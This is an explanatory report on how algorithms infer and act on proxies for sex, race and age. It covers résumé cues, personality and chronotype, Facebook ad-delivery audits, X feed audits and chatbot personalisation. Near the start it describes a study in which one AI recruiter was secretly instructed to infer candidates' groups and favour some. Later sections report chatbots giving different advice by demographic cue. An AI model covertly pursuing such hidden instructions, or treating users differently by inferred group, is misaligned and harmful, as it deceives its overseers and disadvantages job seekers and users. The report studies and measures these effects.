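This is the accumulation of signals from the previous section, although these cues are much stronger than a typical click.

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, October 2026) adapted the method to American jobs, using 8,000 résumés made for the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed the intended ethnicity and sex correctly every time. The white male version of a résumé might list lacrosse, golf and craft beer, while the Hispanic female version listed folklorico dancing and telenovelas. The researchers had written these cues to signal the groups, and they ran the test to check that the cues worked. The cues had to be recognisable because the main experiment used panels of AI recruiters, one of which had secret instructions to infer candidates' groups and favour some of them.

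The 100% result shows that a current model has learned American stereotypes very well and can apply them to a résumé without a name. It doesn't measure how often the model would be right about real applicants, many of whom are white women who like basketball or list no hobbies. People could read such cues too, and in the Singapore study 32 volunteers scored 0.96 for sex and 1.00 for ethnicity once they had seen all the cues.

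### Personality

Trait signals usually reveal less than this. Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). Psychologists express the difference between two groups on a trait as an effect size, d, which is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within each group.

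Schmitt and colleagues (2008), in *Why Can't a Man Be More Like a Woman?*, gave a questionnaire to more than 17,000 people in 55 nations. Women scored higher than men on neuroticism (d = 0.40). The differences in agreeableness (0.15), conscientiousness (0.12) and extraversion (0.10) were much smaller. Traits also vary with age, and older adults tend to be more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic than people in their twenties.

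If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means the curves for men and women overlap by 84%. Someone who guessed sex from neuroticism alone would be right 58% of the time. Adding the three smaller differences would raise this only to about 59%, even if the traits were unrelated. To guess much more accurately, a company would have to combine many such signals, as in the earlier example with 25.

A weak proxy can still produce large differences between groups at a strict cut-off. Suppose a delivery company offers its best-paid emergency shifts to the applicants who score as calmest (lowest on neuroticism), and half the applicants are women.

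| Share of applicants selected | Men selected | Women selected | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 88% | 79% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 58% | 42% | 0.73 |
| 16% | 21% | 12% | 0.54 |
| 2.5% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 0.39 |

Every row covers the same trait and the same people. The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out so quickly at its far end that a small shift in the average greatly changes how many people fall there.

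Companies that infer personality from behaviour may make the problem worse. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis in which predictions from social media data correlated with people's Big Five scores at between 0.29 and 0.40, with neuroticism at 0.33. Adding demographic information improved the predictions for neuroticism and agreeableness, as one would expect if these traits differ between groups.

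An inferred trait can be a much better proxy for group membership than the trait itself. When a model has little information about a person, it gives a cautious estimate close to the average for similar people. If the data reveal that the person is a woman, her estimated neuroticism will be close to the average for women. The estimates for men and women therefore keep the full gap of 0.40 but vary much less within each sex. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.33 with actual neuroticism, the standard deviation within each sex shrinks from 1 to about 0.27, so the gap between the sexes grows from 0.4 to roughly 1.5 standard deviations. Guessing sex from these estimates would be right about 77% of the time. These figures describe the extreme case, in which the data fully reveal sex and the model makes the best possible use of them, but any model that partly infers sex will show some of the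 same effect.

### Chronotype and the calendar

Chronotype also differs between groups. *A Marker for the End of Adolescence* (Roenneberg et al., 2004) showed that people's sleep shifts later through their teens, is latest at around 20 and then gradually moves earlier. Men tend to keep later hours than women until about 50. The evidence on ancestry is more limited. In laboratory research published in 2012, Charmane Eastman and colleagues found that African Americans' body clocks ran on slightly shorter cycles on average than those of white Americans, which should favour earlier hours. Of these characteristics, age probably has the strongest link to chronotype, so an app that rewards early risers is likely to favour older users.

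Dey and Biswas (2026), in *Is It You or Your Environment?*, cite twin-study estimates that genes explain 40–50% of the variation between people, with common genetic variants accounting for only 14 percentage points of that. They also list phone signals that could reveal chronotype, such as when someone first picks up the phone, sends messages or turns off the screen. They propose a framework but don't test how well any of these signals work.

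Kaushik, Askari and colleagues (2024), in *On Automated, Continuous Chronotyping from a Daily Calendar using Machine Learning*, ran such a test with the daily planner app Owaves. Of the 1,460 users who filled in a standard chronotype questionnaire, they kept 142 who were aged 18 to 32, had used the app for at least 14 days and were clearly morning or evening types. The program used what each person had entered for every quarter of an hour, such as work, meals, exercise or sleep, and distinguished the two types with an AUC of 0.70. When the researchers shuffled the times, it did no better than chance, so its predictions depended entirely on when people did things.

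An AUC of 0.70 is modest, especially since leaving out everyone between the morning and evening types made the task easier. Kaushik and colleagues found that the two types kept similar hours much of the time, and they think shared work and class schedules are part of the reason. This is plausible, since an evening type with a nine o'clock lecture has to be up for it, but they had no data on anyone's obligations. People's habits also varied a lot from day to day.

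Roy, Bhattacharya and Kaski (2025), in *Tracking behavioural differences across chronotypes*, analysed a year of data from 19 people in Finland who wore sleep-tracking rings. Evening types slept later on their free days, when people can generally follow their own rhythm more closely. With so few participants, the study provides little evidence about the size of the effect.

A calendar therefore reflects both a person's chronotype and the constraints on their schedule, much like the language app's record of lesson times. A late chronotype may be a proxy for youth, and shift work may be a proxy for whichever groups do most of it locally. Comparing workdays with days off would help to separate chronotype from schedule, provided the company knows which days a person has off, since a shift worker's are often not Saturday and Sunday.

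### From revealing a group to using it

Prediction studies show that someone could work out a person's group from the data. They can't show that a deployed system does so, because researchers train or instruct their programs to guess the group, while a company usually wants to predict something else. Prince and Schwarcz argued that whether the company's model uses information about groups depends on how much that information improves its predictions.

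In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the strength of proxies by how well the other inputs predicted the protected characteristic, using the AUC. They then deliberately corrupted the data, in some versions by changing favourable outcomes for the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones, as a prejudiced lender or doctor might have recorded them. Strong proxies let a model learn the prejudice in such records, and this combination did far more harm than having too few members of the group in the data, which people often blame for discrimination.

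The Singapore résumés show that traits can reveal a candidate's group much more strongly than they affect how the candidate is treated. The models could identify the candidates' groups almost perfectly, but when they compared each résumé with a version that had no cues, the best-treated group's résumés won only about 6.5 percentage points more often, on average, than the worst-treated group's. The gap had a consistent direction, with Chinese and white candidates generally ahead of Indian and Malay ones. In a further test, where the résumés differed only in the languages listed, all four models chose the Chinese-associated version most often. This doesn't prove that the models inferred ethnicity and acted on it. They may have given more weight to Mandarin than to Malay or Tamil, which would disadvantage the same people.

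A low score in a prediction study doesn't clear a system either, as the example of the health app's evening prompt showed.

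## Experiments on advertising and social media feeds

Researchers study deployed systems from the outside by buying adverts or opening accounts on a real platform. They change one thing at a time and record who sees what.

### How a paired-ad test works

An advertiser on Facebook writes an advert, sets a budget and chooses which users may see the advert (targeting). Facebook then picks which of those users actually see it (delivery). Whenever there is room for an advert on a user's screen, Facebook runs an auction among the adverts whose targeting includes that user. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Facebook also considers how often people respond to the advert and how interesting it expects this user to find it.

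Small differences in these predictions can have a large effect on who sees an advert. In a simplified auction, an advert's score is its bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose an employer bids £1 per click, and the platform expects 2.1% of men and 1.9% of women to click. The advert scores 2.1p for each man and 1.9p for each woman. If the best rival advert always scores 2p, the employer wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. In practice rivals' scores vary, which reduces the effect, but an employer who targeted everyone can still end up with a mostly male audience.

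A mostly male audience doesn't prove that this has happened. More men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have been paying more to reach women. A paired-ad test is designed to remove these explanations:

1. The researchers write two adverts that differ in a chosen respect, such as the job on offer.
2. They give both adverts the same target audience, budget and bidding settings.
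3. They run both at the same time, so that both face the same users and the same rival advertisers.
4. They compare the share of men, or of Black people, among those who saw each advert.

If men make up 60% of both audiences, the test finds no skew, even though both audiences are mostly men. If they make up 60% of one audience and 45% of the other, the platform must have handled the two adverts differently, because the advertiser's targeting was identical. When each advert reaches 1,500 people, a gap of about three percentage points is enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

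Facebook tells advertisers the sex, age and region of the people they reached, but not their race. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) used region as a proxy for race, with the help of public voter records from North Carolina, which include race. They uploaded a target list that contained only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from the others, so they could count a view in one of the first regions as a view by a Black voter. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen regions, for example because people were travelling, and the researchers couldn't assign a race to those. Where no voter file lists race, auditors have to guess it, and their errors can hide a real skew.

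### The first results

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts. They first followed up a study in which Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that an advert for education in science and technology reached more men than women, even though women clicked on such adverts more often. Lambrecht and Tucker suspected that women cost more to reach. To test this, Ali and colleagues ran identical adverts with daily budgets between $1 and $50. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest, so a low budget alone can reduce the share of women who see an advert.

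The content of an advert affected who saw it far more than the budget did. With the budget fixed, an advert for bodybuilding reached over 75% men on average, and one for cosmetics reached over 90% women. When the researchers tested the parts of the adverts separately, the image accounted for most of the difference. They also swapped the two images after six and a half hours, and within an hour the proportions of men and women reached had reversed, although neither sex had noticeably changed how often it clicked.

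This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the images itself instead of learning from users' reactions. To check, the researchers made a set of stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the picture. When the ads targeted all American users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible masculine pictures and about 45% men for the invisible feminine ones. Users couldn't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so this is unusually good evidence of how the system worked internally, which the researchers couldn't inspect directly.

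They then advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different images for each. The audience for the lumber job adverts was over 90% men and over 70% white, while the audience for the janitor adverts was over 65% women and over 75% Black. The audiences for housing adverts differed little by sex, but their estimated share of white people ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale.

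These figures describe the researchers' own adverts, and a lumber company's adverts might reach a different audience. The job adverts also differed in text, image and linked page, so the test can't show which of these caused the skew.

Facebook told The Intercept that it stands against discrimination in any form, and that the important changes it had made to its targeting tools were only a first step. Ali and colleagues argued that limits on targeting can't fix a skew that arises in delivery. Such limits might make the skew matter more, because advertisers who can no longer choose a narrow audience leave the platform to decide more of who sees their ads.

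### Adverts for similar opportunities

American employment law accepts a skew in who sees a job advert if it results from legitimate differences in qualifications, as MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) explains. An employer might therefore argue that adverts for lumberjacks and nurses should reach different people because the jobs need different skills. To rule out this explanation, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) paired jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. One pair was driving jobs at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery delivery company where most are women.

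On Facebook, the Domino's advert reached a mostly male audience and the Instacart advert a mostly female one, according to DW's *Study unveils gender bias in Facebook job ads*. On LinkedIn, the two adverts reached nearly the same proportion of women, so a large job platform can evidently deliver such adverts without this skew. Piotr Sapieżyński, who worked on the 2019 study but not on this one, told MIT Technology Review that the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries is negligible. He conceded that someone could argue there is a bigger difference between selling cars and selling jewellery, another pair in the audit.

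The campaign group Global Witness later paid Facebook to show real job adverts with neutral wording and pictures, and found that their delivery also differed by sex. In October 2026, Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* reported that the Dutch human rights institute had since ruled on the matter.

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the idea behind their 2021 audit to race and education. They used the fact that Black students make up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. They paired for-profit and public colleges that accept about half or more of their applicants and offer part-time online degrees. Each advert ran for 24 hours with a budget of $50 and targeted a list of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina.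 They ran every test twice, swapping the regions from which they took Black and white voters, so that local tastes couldn't be mistaken for racial differences.

The first adverts were deliberately plain. They showed a campus or a logo and used the same headline apart from the college's name.

| For-profit college (Black students) | Public college (Black students) | Tests with a significant skew |
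|---|---|---|
| Strayer (79%) | Colorado State (7%) | 2 of 2 |
| American InterContinental (29%) | Fort Hays State (2%) | 1 of 2 |
| Monroe (42%) | Arizona State (7%) | 2 of 2 |

In all six tests, the for-profit college's audience had a larger share of Black people. The researchers then switched to adverts the colleges had used themselves, which tended to show Black faces for the for-profit colleges and white faces for the public ones. This raised the gap in one Strayer test from 7 to 11 percentage points, and the skew became significant for all three pairs. A college that wants to reach everyone may not realise that its choice of photograph influences who sees the advert.

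Further tests used three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black people made up 52% of the audience for DeVry's advert and 44% for Colorado State's. The skew was in the same direction for the other two universities and was significant for two of the three.

Seeing an advert for a for-profit college may itself be a disadvantage, whereas in most advertising cases the worry is that a group misses an opportunity. Imana and colleagues cite research in which students at for-profit colleges defaulted on more loans and earned less than comparable students elsewhere. A platform that shows adverts for these colleges to more Black people may help to preserve the existing pattern of enrolment, even when a college targets everyone equally. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had by then introduced its Variance Reduction System to even out the delivery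 of housing, job and credit adverts, but the system didn't cover education. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) later assessed the system.

The colleges in a pair are less interchangeable than two delivery jobs. For instance, Black users may know Strayer better and so find its advert more relevant. Imana and colleagues reduced this problem by avoiding elite colleges and advertising to people in another state, but they couldn't remove it. They point out that under the American concept of disparate impact, a platform may have to justify a large racial difference in outcomes whatever its source.

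Only the gap between paired adverts means much, because both adverts share the same distortion. In an extra test, the researchers used Florida and North Carolina as the two regions. The audience for one for-profit college's advert was 52% Black with the states one way round and 70% Black with them swapped, so a single advert's figure would have been almost meaningless.

### Why the cause stays hidden

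*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three main causes of skewed delivery. The platform may predict that an advert is more relevant to one group, other advertisers may make one group more expensive to reach, or groups may really differ in how often they respond.

Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency that wanted its Google Search adverts for small-business support to reach men and women equally. Between April and November 2024, the adverts consistently reached more users Google had labelled male than female. Because this was a real campaign and not a paired test, any of the three causes could have been at work. Search adverts also appear only when someone searches for something related, and more men may have been looking for help with starting a business. Google also couldn't assign a sex to some users, and Corpus and Koenecke warn that these people are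 more likely to be poor or non-binary.

Comparing paired adverts controls fairly well for competition from other advertisers. Higher prices for reaching women can push any advert towards men, but they can't push a bodybuilding advert towards men and a cosmetics advert towards women at the same time. Smaller differences between the two audiences are less conclusive. If women cost more to reach, an advert that appeals more to everybody might win auctions for both sexes, while a less appealing one wins only the cheaper auctions for men. The adverts would then reach different audiences even if the platform expected men and women to respond in the same way. Giving both adverts the same budget limits this effect but may not remove it.

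It is harder to tell a stereotype from an accurate forecast. A system that predicts men are twice as likely as women to click on a lumber advert will send it mostly to men, whether or not the prediction is correct. Comparing the click rates of the men and women who saw the advert doesn't settle the matter, because the platform may have shown it only to the women it predicted were most likely to click.

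Zang notes in *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* that Facebook doesn't ask users for their race. The racial gaps in delivery therefore probably came from other data that differ by race. Until August 2020, Facebook inferred a "multicultural affinity" from users' behaviour and let advertisers target people by it. Outsiders can't tell whether the delivery system used an inferred category like this one or added up many small signals, as in the earlier example with 25.

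### Facebook's group-blind audience tool

A lawsuit gave researchers a rare chance to compare versions of Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool that did and didn't use protected characteristics. The tool takes a list of people from an advertiser, such as existing customers, and finds other users who resemble them. In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide housing adverts from protected groups. Facebook settled a year later and agreed to change the tool for housing, job and credit adverts.

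The modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, ignored users' age, sex, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests and postcode. The ordinary tool remained available for other adverts, so Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, could give the same list to both and compare the results.

To test for bias by sex, the researchers drew seven lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, ranging from all women to all men. They used each tool to turn each list into an audience of about 2.3 million Americans, then showed all the audiences the same bland advert for Google's search engine. They couldn't use a job advert, because Facebook would have recognised it and blocked the ordinary tool.

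When the source list was all women, 96.1% of the people reached through the ordinary tool were women, compared with 91.2% through the modified tool. When the list was all men, the figures were over 99% and over 95% men. Removing the fields more than doubled the men's share of the audience built from women, from 3.9% to 8.8%, but that audience was still far from balanced. Both tools also reproduced the ages on a list. They differed most for lists of people aged 65 and over, where the modified tool's audience was up to six years younger on average.

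These percentages include some skew from the delivery stage. When half the people on the list were men, men made up about 70% of the people reached through the ordinary tool. This skew towards men affected both tools, so the comparison between them still holds.

This is redundant encoding in a working commercial product. The people whose other data most resemble those of 10,000 women are mostly women, so the modified tool could select mostly women without having to infer anyone's sex.

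For race, the researchers couldn't rely on Facebook's delivery reports and didn't run any adverts. They built audiences from lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, then measured how far each audience overlapped with two separate reference lists, one of 900,000 Black voters and one of 900,000 white voters. Facebook estimates how many people an advertiser can reach in a day, and it lets advertisers exclude a list. In the researchers' worked example:

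- The white reference list alone could reach 81,000 people.
- The audience under test could reach 397,000.
- The same audience without anyone on the white reference list could reach 360,000.

Of the 81,000 white voters whom Facebook could reach, 37,000 (46%) were in both groups. Repeating this with the Black reference list completes the comparison.

| List given to the tool | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
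|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Ordinary | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Modified | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Ordinary | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Modified | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The modified tool reproduced the racial make-up of the list about as closely as the ordinary one. In repeated tests with lists of Black voters, its results were slightly more skewed. This is less surprising given that the settlement removed sex and age, which the ordinary tool may have used directly, whereas Facebook didn't ask users for their race.

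This method has serious limits. It shows what share of some known voters ended up in an audience, but not what share of the audience was Black or white. In the worked example, the white voters made up only 37,000 of the 397,000 people, and the race of most of the others was unknown. Facebook also gives its estimates as broad ranges, and the researchers used the lower end. Sapiezynski and colleagues call their results on race suggestive, not conclusive.

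The overlaps also suggest that the tools picked up more than race. A random 1% of Americans would include about 1% of the voters on either reference list, but the modified tool included between 10% and 62%. It evidently favoured people from North Carolina, even though it ignored postcodes. Facebook hasn't published the full list of inputs, so the reason could be other location data, shared local interests or something else.

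Zang tested both tools separately in January 2020 and January 2021 and also found that each favoured whichever racial group dominated the advertiser's list. The effect was stronger when the people on the list had stereotypical names or postcodes. When the list was made up of Black voters with such names or postcodes, 93% of the North Carolina voters in the ordinary tool's audience were Black in 2020, and 94% in 2021.

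To see what this might mean for a real employer, Sapiezynski and colleagues tried to advertise to people who resembled Facebook's own staff. They generated 12 million possible company e-mail addresses. Facebook matched 11,000 of these to users, and the researchers used the matches as input to the modified tool. A generic job advert then reached an audience that was 88% male, compared with 54% for an audience built from random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second. Facebook's workforce was 63% male at the time, so the first audience was more male than the staff. This was one experiment with one employer, and the matched users may not have been typical of the staff.

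Facebook had removed the fields it promised to remove, but the remaining data were enough to reproduce most of the skew. The researchers did not accuse the company of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly.

### Changing one detail of an account

Another kind of experiment keeps a user's profile or behaviour the same and changes a label such as sex or age. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) compared the jobs that China's four largest job boards recommended to male and female job seekers with otherwise identical profiles. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less (20 yuan on a monthly salary of 10,000 yuan) and required 0.9% less experience. They also came from smaller firms, and their descriptions contained slightly more stereotypically female wording, such as requests for patience.

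Social media feeds are harder to test because they respond to everything a user does. Researchers have long used fake accounts that follow a script, but scripted accounts behave unrealistically. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, operate the accounts instead. They ran 1,120 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

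The team wrote 14 personas, each with a background based on census data and a set of political views based on survey research. GPT-4o read each post in an account's feed and decided, in keeping with the persona, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona controlled 80 accounts, divided into four groups of 20. One group had a profile that matched the persona. The other three each changed one detail that X could see:

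- For age, the researchers entered a different date of birth.
- For gender, they used a different display name.
- For location, they connected through an internet address in a different place.

The persona's instructions stayed the same, so if a young progressive's profile gave an older person's date of birth, GPT-4o still chose posts as the young progressive would. A consistent difference between the groups' feeds would therefore reflect X's response to the date of birth.

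Each account had eight sessions of about ten minutes a day, half in the "For You" feed, where X's algorithm selects the posts, and half in the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers classified more than 200,000 views of posts. For each kind of content, such as toxic or political posts, they subtracted its share of the Following feed from its share of the For You feed. They tested whether changing a label changed this difference.

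On average, the labels made little difference. Of 18 combinations of label and content, two were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and about one would be expected by chance. An older age increased the extra toxic content by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced the extra polarising content by 1.6 percentage points. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Gender had no significant effect on any type of content.

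The averages may hide opposing effects. When Morosini and colleagues analysed each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and a joint test for each kind of content rejected the hypothesis that the labels had no effect on any persona. The same change of gender or location could increase left-leaning posts for one persona and reduce them for another. Each group had only 20 accounts, too few to identify reliably which personas were affected, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

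The personas' political views made a much clearer difference, although X could learn of them only from what the accounts did and whom they followed. Toxic posts were 80% more common in the For You feed than in the Following feed for left-leaning personas, but there was no clear difference for right-leaning ones. Part of this contrast could come from the accounts each persona followed, because the Following feed is the baseline.

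The results come from new accounts during an exceptional month, and X may rely on profile details differently for long-standing users. The researchers also couldn't confirm that X had inferred a gender from the display name. If it hadn't, the lack of an effect provides little evidence about how X treats men and women. X has since published the source code of its recommendation system, but outsiders still can't check how it uses a name or a date of birth without the trained model and the data behind it.

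The design also excludes the behavioural signals most likely to act as proxies. Real 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds differ in what they like, whom they follow and when they are online, but the experiment deliberately gave both ages the same habits. The feeds of real younger and older users could therefore differ greatly, even though the experiment found small average effects.

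## Experiments on chatbots that adapt to the user

A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, whereas a social media feed chooses among existing posts. Researchers call it implicit personalisation when a language model changes its answer because of cues in a user's name, dialect, interests or earlier messages, although nobody has told it the user's group. In the examples from Yan, Wu and Le's *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a user may get different recommendations after mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration, writing "no cap" or asking about playground games.

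A language model generates each word based on all the text in its input, including the user's earlier messages and, in products such as ChatGPT, notes saved from previous conversations. If a user has just been talking about her grandchildren, this can make some words more likely in an answer about investing, even if the model never infers her age.

### Changing one cue

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a chatbot the same question several times and change only the cue about the user's group. They usually pick questions whose right answer doesn't depend on that group, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss, and put a line such as "User name is Tyrone" before them. The idea comes from tests of employers. In a 2004 American study, fictitious job applications with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

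A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a difference between two answers doesn't show that it is adapting to the user. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or an engineering degree. ChatGPT gave both kinds of answer, in proportions that varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared.

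Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT requests with different names attached. They found no significant differences in accuracy or clarity between answers for male and female names, and harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and above 2% when the oldest model wrote stories. Like the experiment on X, this one leaves out differences in real users' behaviour, such as what men and women ask and how they word it.

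### The same group, cued six ways

Two teams published studies in January 2026 that tested whether the choice of cue matters. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's gender, ethnicity or age to seven models. For four of these, they stated the characteristic or used a name typical of the group, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds a company's instructions to the model. For the other two, they put an earlier conversation before the question, either from a real person or from a language model playing one.

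The team collected 10.5 million answers to questions about salaries, symptoms, legal rights, benefits and other subjects. In the salary questions, a user describes a job offer and asks what starting pay to request. According to the paper's summary, the models advised older users to ask for up to $5,000 more. The detailed results include larger gaps, but only when the models were given the user's age explicitly.

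| How the model learned the user's age | Extra salary for users aged 55 and over, compared with 18–34 |
|---|---|
| Stated in the user's message | $7,849 |
| Stated in the system prompt | $5,286 |
| Conversation written by a language model | $276 |
| Name in the system prompt | $78 |
| Name in the user's message | $58 |
| Conversation with a real person | −$177 |

*Only the first two differences are statistically significant.*

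Weeber and colleagues suggest that the models may assume older people have more experience. This assumption would be reasonable if the question didn't mention experience, but the sample question gives the applicant's degree and years of relevant work.

The results for other characteristics also depended on the cue. Across 24 combinations of task and characteristic, stating the characteristic in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20, real conversations in nine, and a name in the system prompt in only one. The direction of the difference sometimes changed too. One task asked the models who was in the wrong in disputes posted on Reddit, and the researchers counted an answer as accurate if it matched the community's verdict. When users stated their ethnicity, the models were four percentage points more accurate for white users than for Black users. With real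 conversations, they were about one point more accurate for Black users.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that which group did better often depended on the cue used to signal a user's race or gender. They compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million prompts, and asked three models for health, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users did significantly better than white users with at least one cue and significantly worse with another. The same was true of men and women in eight of the nine. A researcher who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender, though the majority isn't necessarily right.

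Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the cues, while Tonneau and colleagues report about 0.84 between names and explicit labels and only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. Much of this gap probably arises because the teams correlated different things. Weeber's team compared the answers themselves, and any sensible model will suggest more money for a software engineer than for a museum educator whatever the cue, which raises the correlations. Tonneau's team first subtracted the answer the model gave without a cue, so their correlations compare only the changes the cues caused.

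### Why the cues disagree

One reason is that models often miss the characteristic the researchers meant to signal. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess each user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 recognised Black users 99% of the time when given an explicit label. Llama recognised them from a name in 5–11% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 9–36%, depending on the list of names. When the cue was an earlier conversation, every model did so less than 2% of the time.

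A cue can also change a chatbot's answers without the model inferring the user's group. To test dialect, the researchers rewrote the prompts in African American Vernacular English, for example "I done had unexplained weight loss". The model OLMo 2 never inferred from this that the user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of any other model. Depending on the task, outcomes for the dialect were between 8% lower and 8% higher than for standard English. For a Black user who writes this way, it makes little difference whether the model has identified her race. The health app's evening prompt similarly produced unequal results without anyone inferring a group.

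In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) looked for the features of a conversation that change a chatbot's advice. They added questions about salaries, symptoms, benefits, law and politics to the end of more than 34,000 conversations written by people who had reported their own characteristics. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883, but individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000.

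The best predictor was the topic of conversation. Llama suggested higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or looking for work. Younger people more often talk to chatbots about looking for work, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Users in Europe and the Americas talked more about animals, and for no obvious medical reason, the models were more likely to send people to a doctor if they had discussed pets than if they had the same symptoms but had not.

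Conversation topic is therefore a proxy variable, though a weak one. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical model, the influence of the group characteristics fell by only about 15%. They also asked a large model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven characteristics from a single conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common group, but only for gender and English proficiency. Zaman and Garimella got better results from people's complete ChatGPT histories, which contain far more text, so a chatbot that remembers months of conversation may have much more information about a user than the models in these experiments had.

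### A signal inside the model

These experiments compare answers without looking at how the model produces them. In August 2026, Yan and colleagues examined the activations of five open models as the models recommended films. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. The researchers wanted to know whether cues change the activations in a way that predicts how much the recommendations will change.

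They started from 50 scenarios and had GPT-4o write matched conversations for each, on the same sequence of topics. Each matched triplet contained one conversation with implicit cues to a group, one with neutral remarks in their place, and one that stated the group outright. All ended with a request for five films. The researchers repeated this for nine groups, defined by race, gender or age, and measured the internal effect of the implicit cues as follows:

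1. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the request in the cued and the neutral conversation.
2. They subtracted one list of numbers from the other.
3. They divided the size of the difference by the size of the activations for the request alone, so that layers with larger numbers would not dominate.

Written as a formula, the signal is

s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

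where A stands for the activations and the double bars for the length of the list, treated as a vector. The researchers used only layers that carried the cue's effect on the output. They found these by activation patching, in which one copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes.

Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white users did not change any model's recommendations. For Black-associated and child-associated cues, the recommended films changed more in conversations where the internal signal was larger. For Black-associated cues, the correlation between the signal and the increase in films stereotypically linked to the group was between 0.72 and 0.85. The highest correlation in the study, 0.87, was between the signal and how much the films' plots had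 changed, for Asian-associated cues in Llama. The correlation was mostly weak in conditions where the recommendations barely changed.

Real conversations usually contain several cues at once, so the researchers also combined them in pairs. Inside the model, the signal for two cues was roughly a weighted sum of the separate signals. In Llama, the average weights for race and gender were 0.84 and 0.80, whereas simple addition would give weights of 1. The combined shift in film recommendations was 28–38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. For example, if one cue alone moved the recommendations by 10 units and another by 8, both together would move them by about 11 to 13 units.

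To test whether the signal causes the change, Yan and colleagues removed it while the model was writing. They averaged the signal for a characteristic over many conversations to get a direction v, then replaced the activations h with

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Setting α = 1 removes exactly the part of h that points along v, and larger values subtract more than that. In conversations with both race and age cues, removing the race direction from the model Qwen3-8B at α = 5 cut the share of race-stereotyped films by 13 percentage points, or about two fewer such films across three five-film lists. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. On a broader measure of how much the films changed, the method had up to nine times the effect of telling Qwen to ignore demographics. Such an instruction sometimes made another model, Mistral, follow the cues more closely.

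Removing one characteristic without affecting another was harder. Stereotyping based on the targeted characteristic fell significantly in only seven of 18 tests, and the other characteristic stayed unchanged in only three of those. In Mistral, gender stereotyping in films fell by 17 points, while racial stereotyping hardly changed. In Qwen, stereotyping by race and by age both fell.

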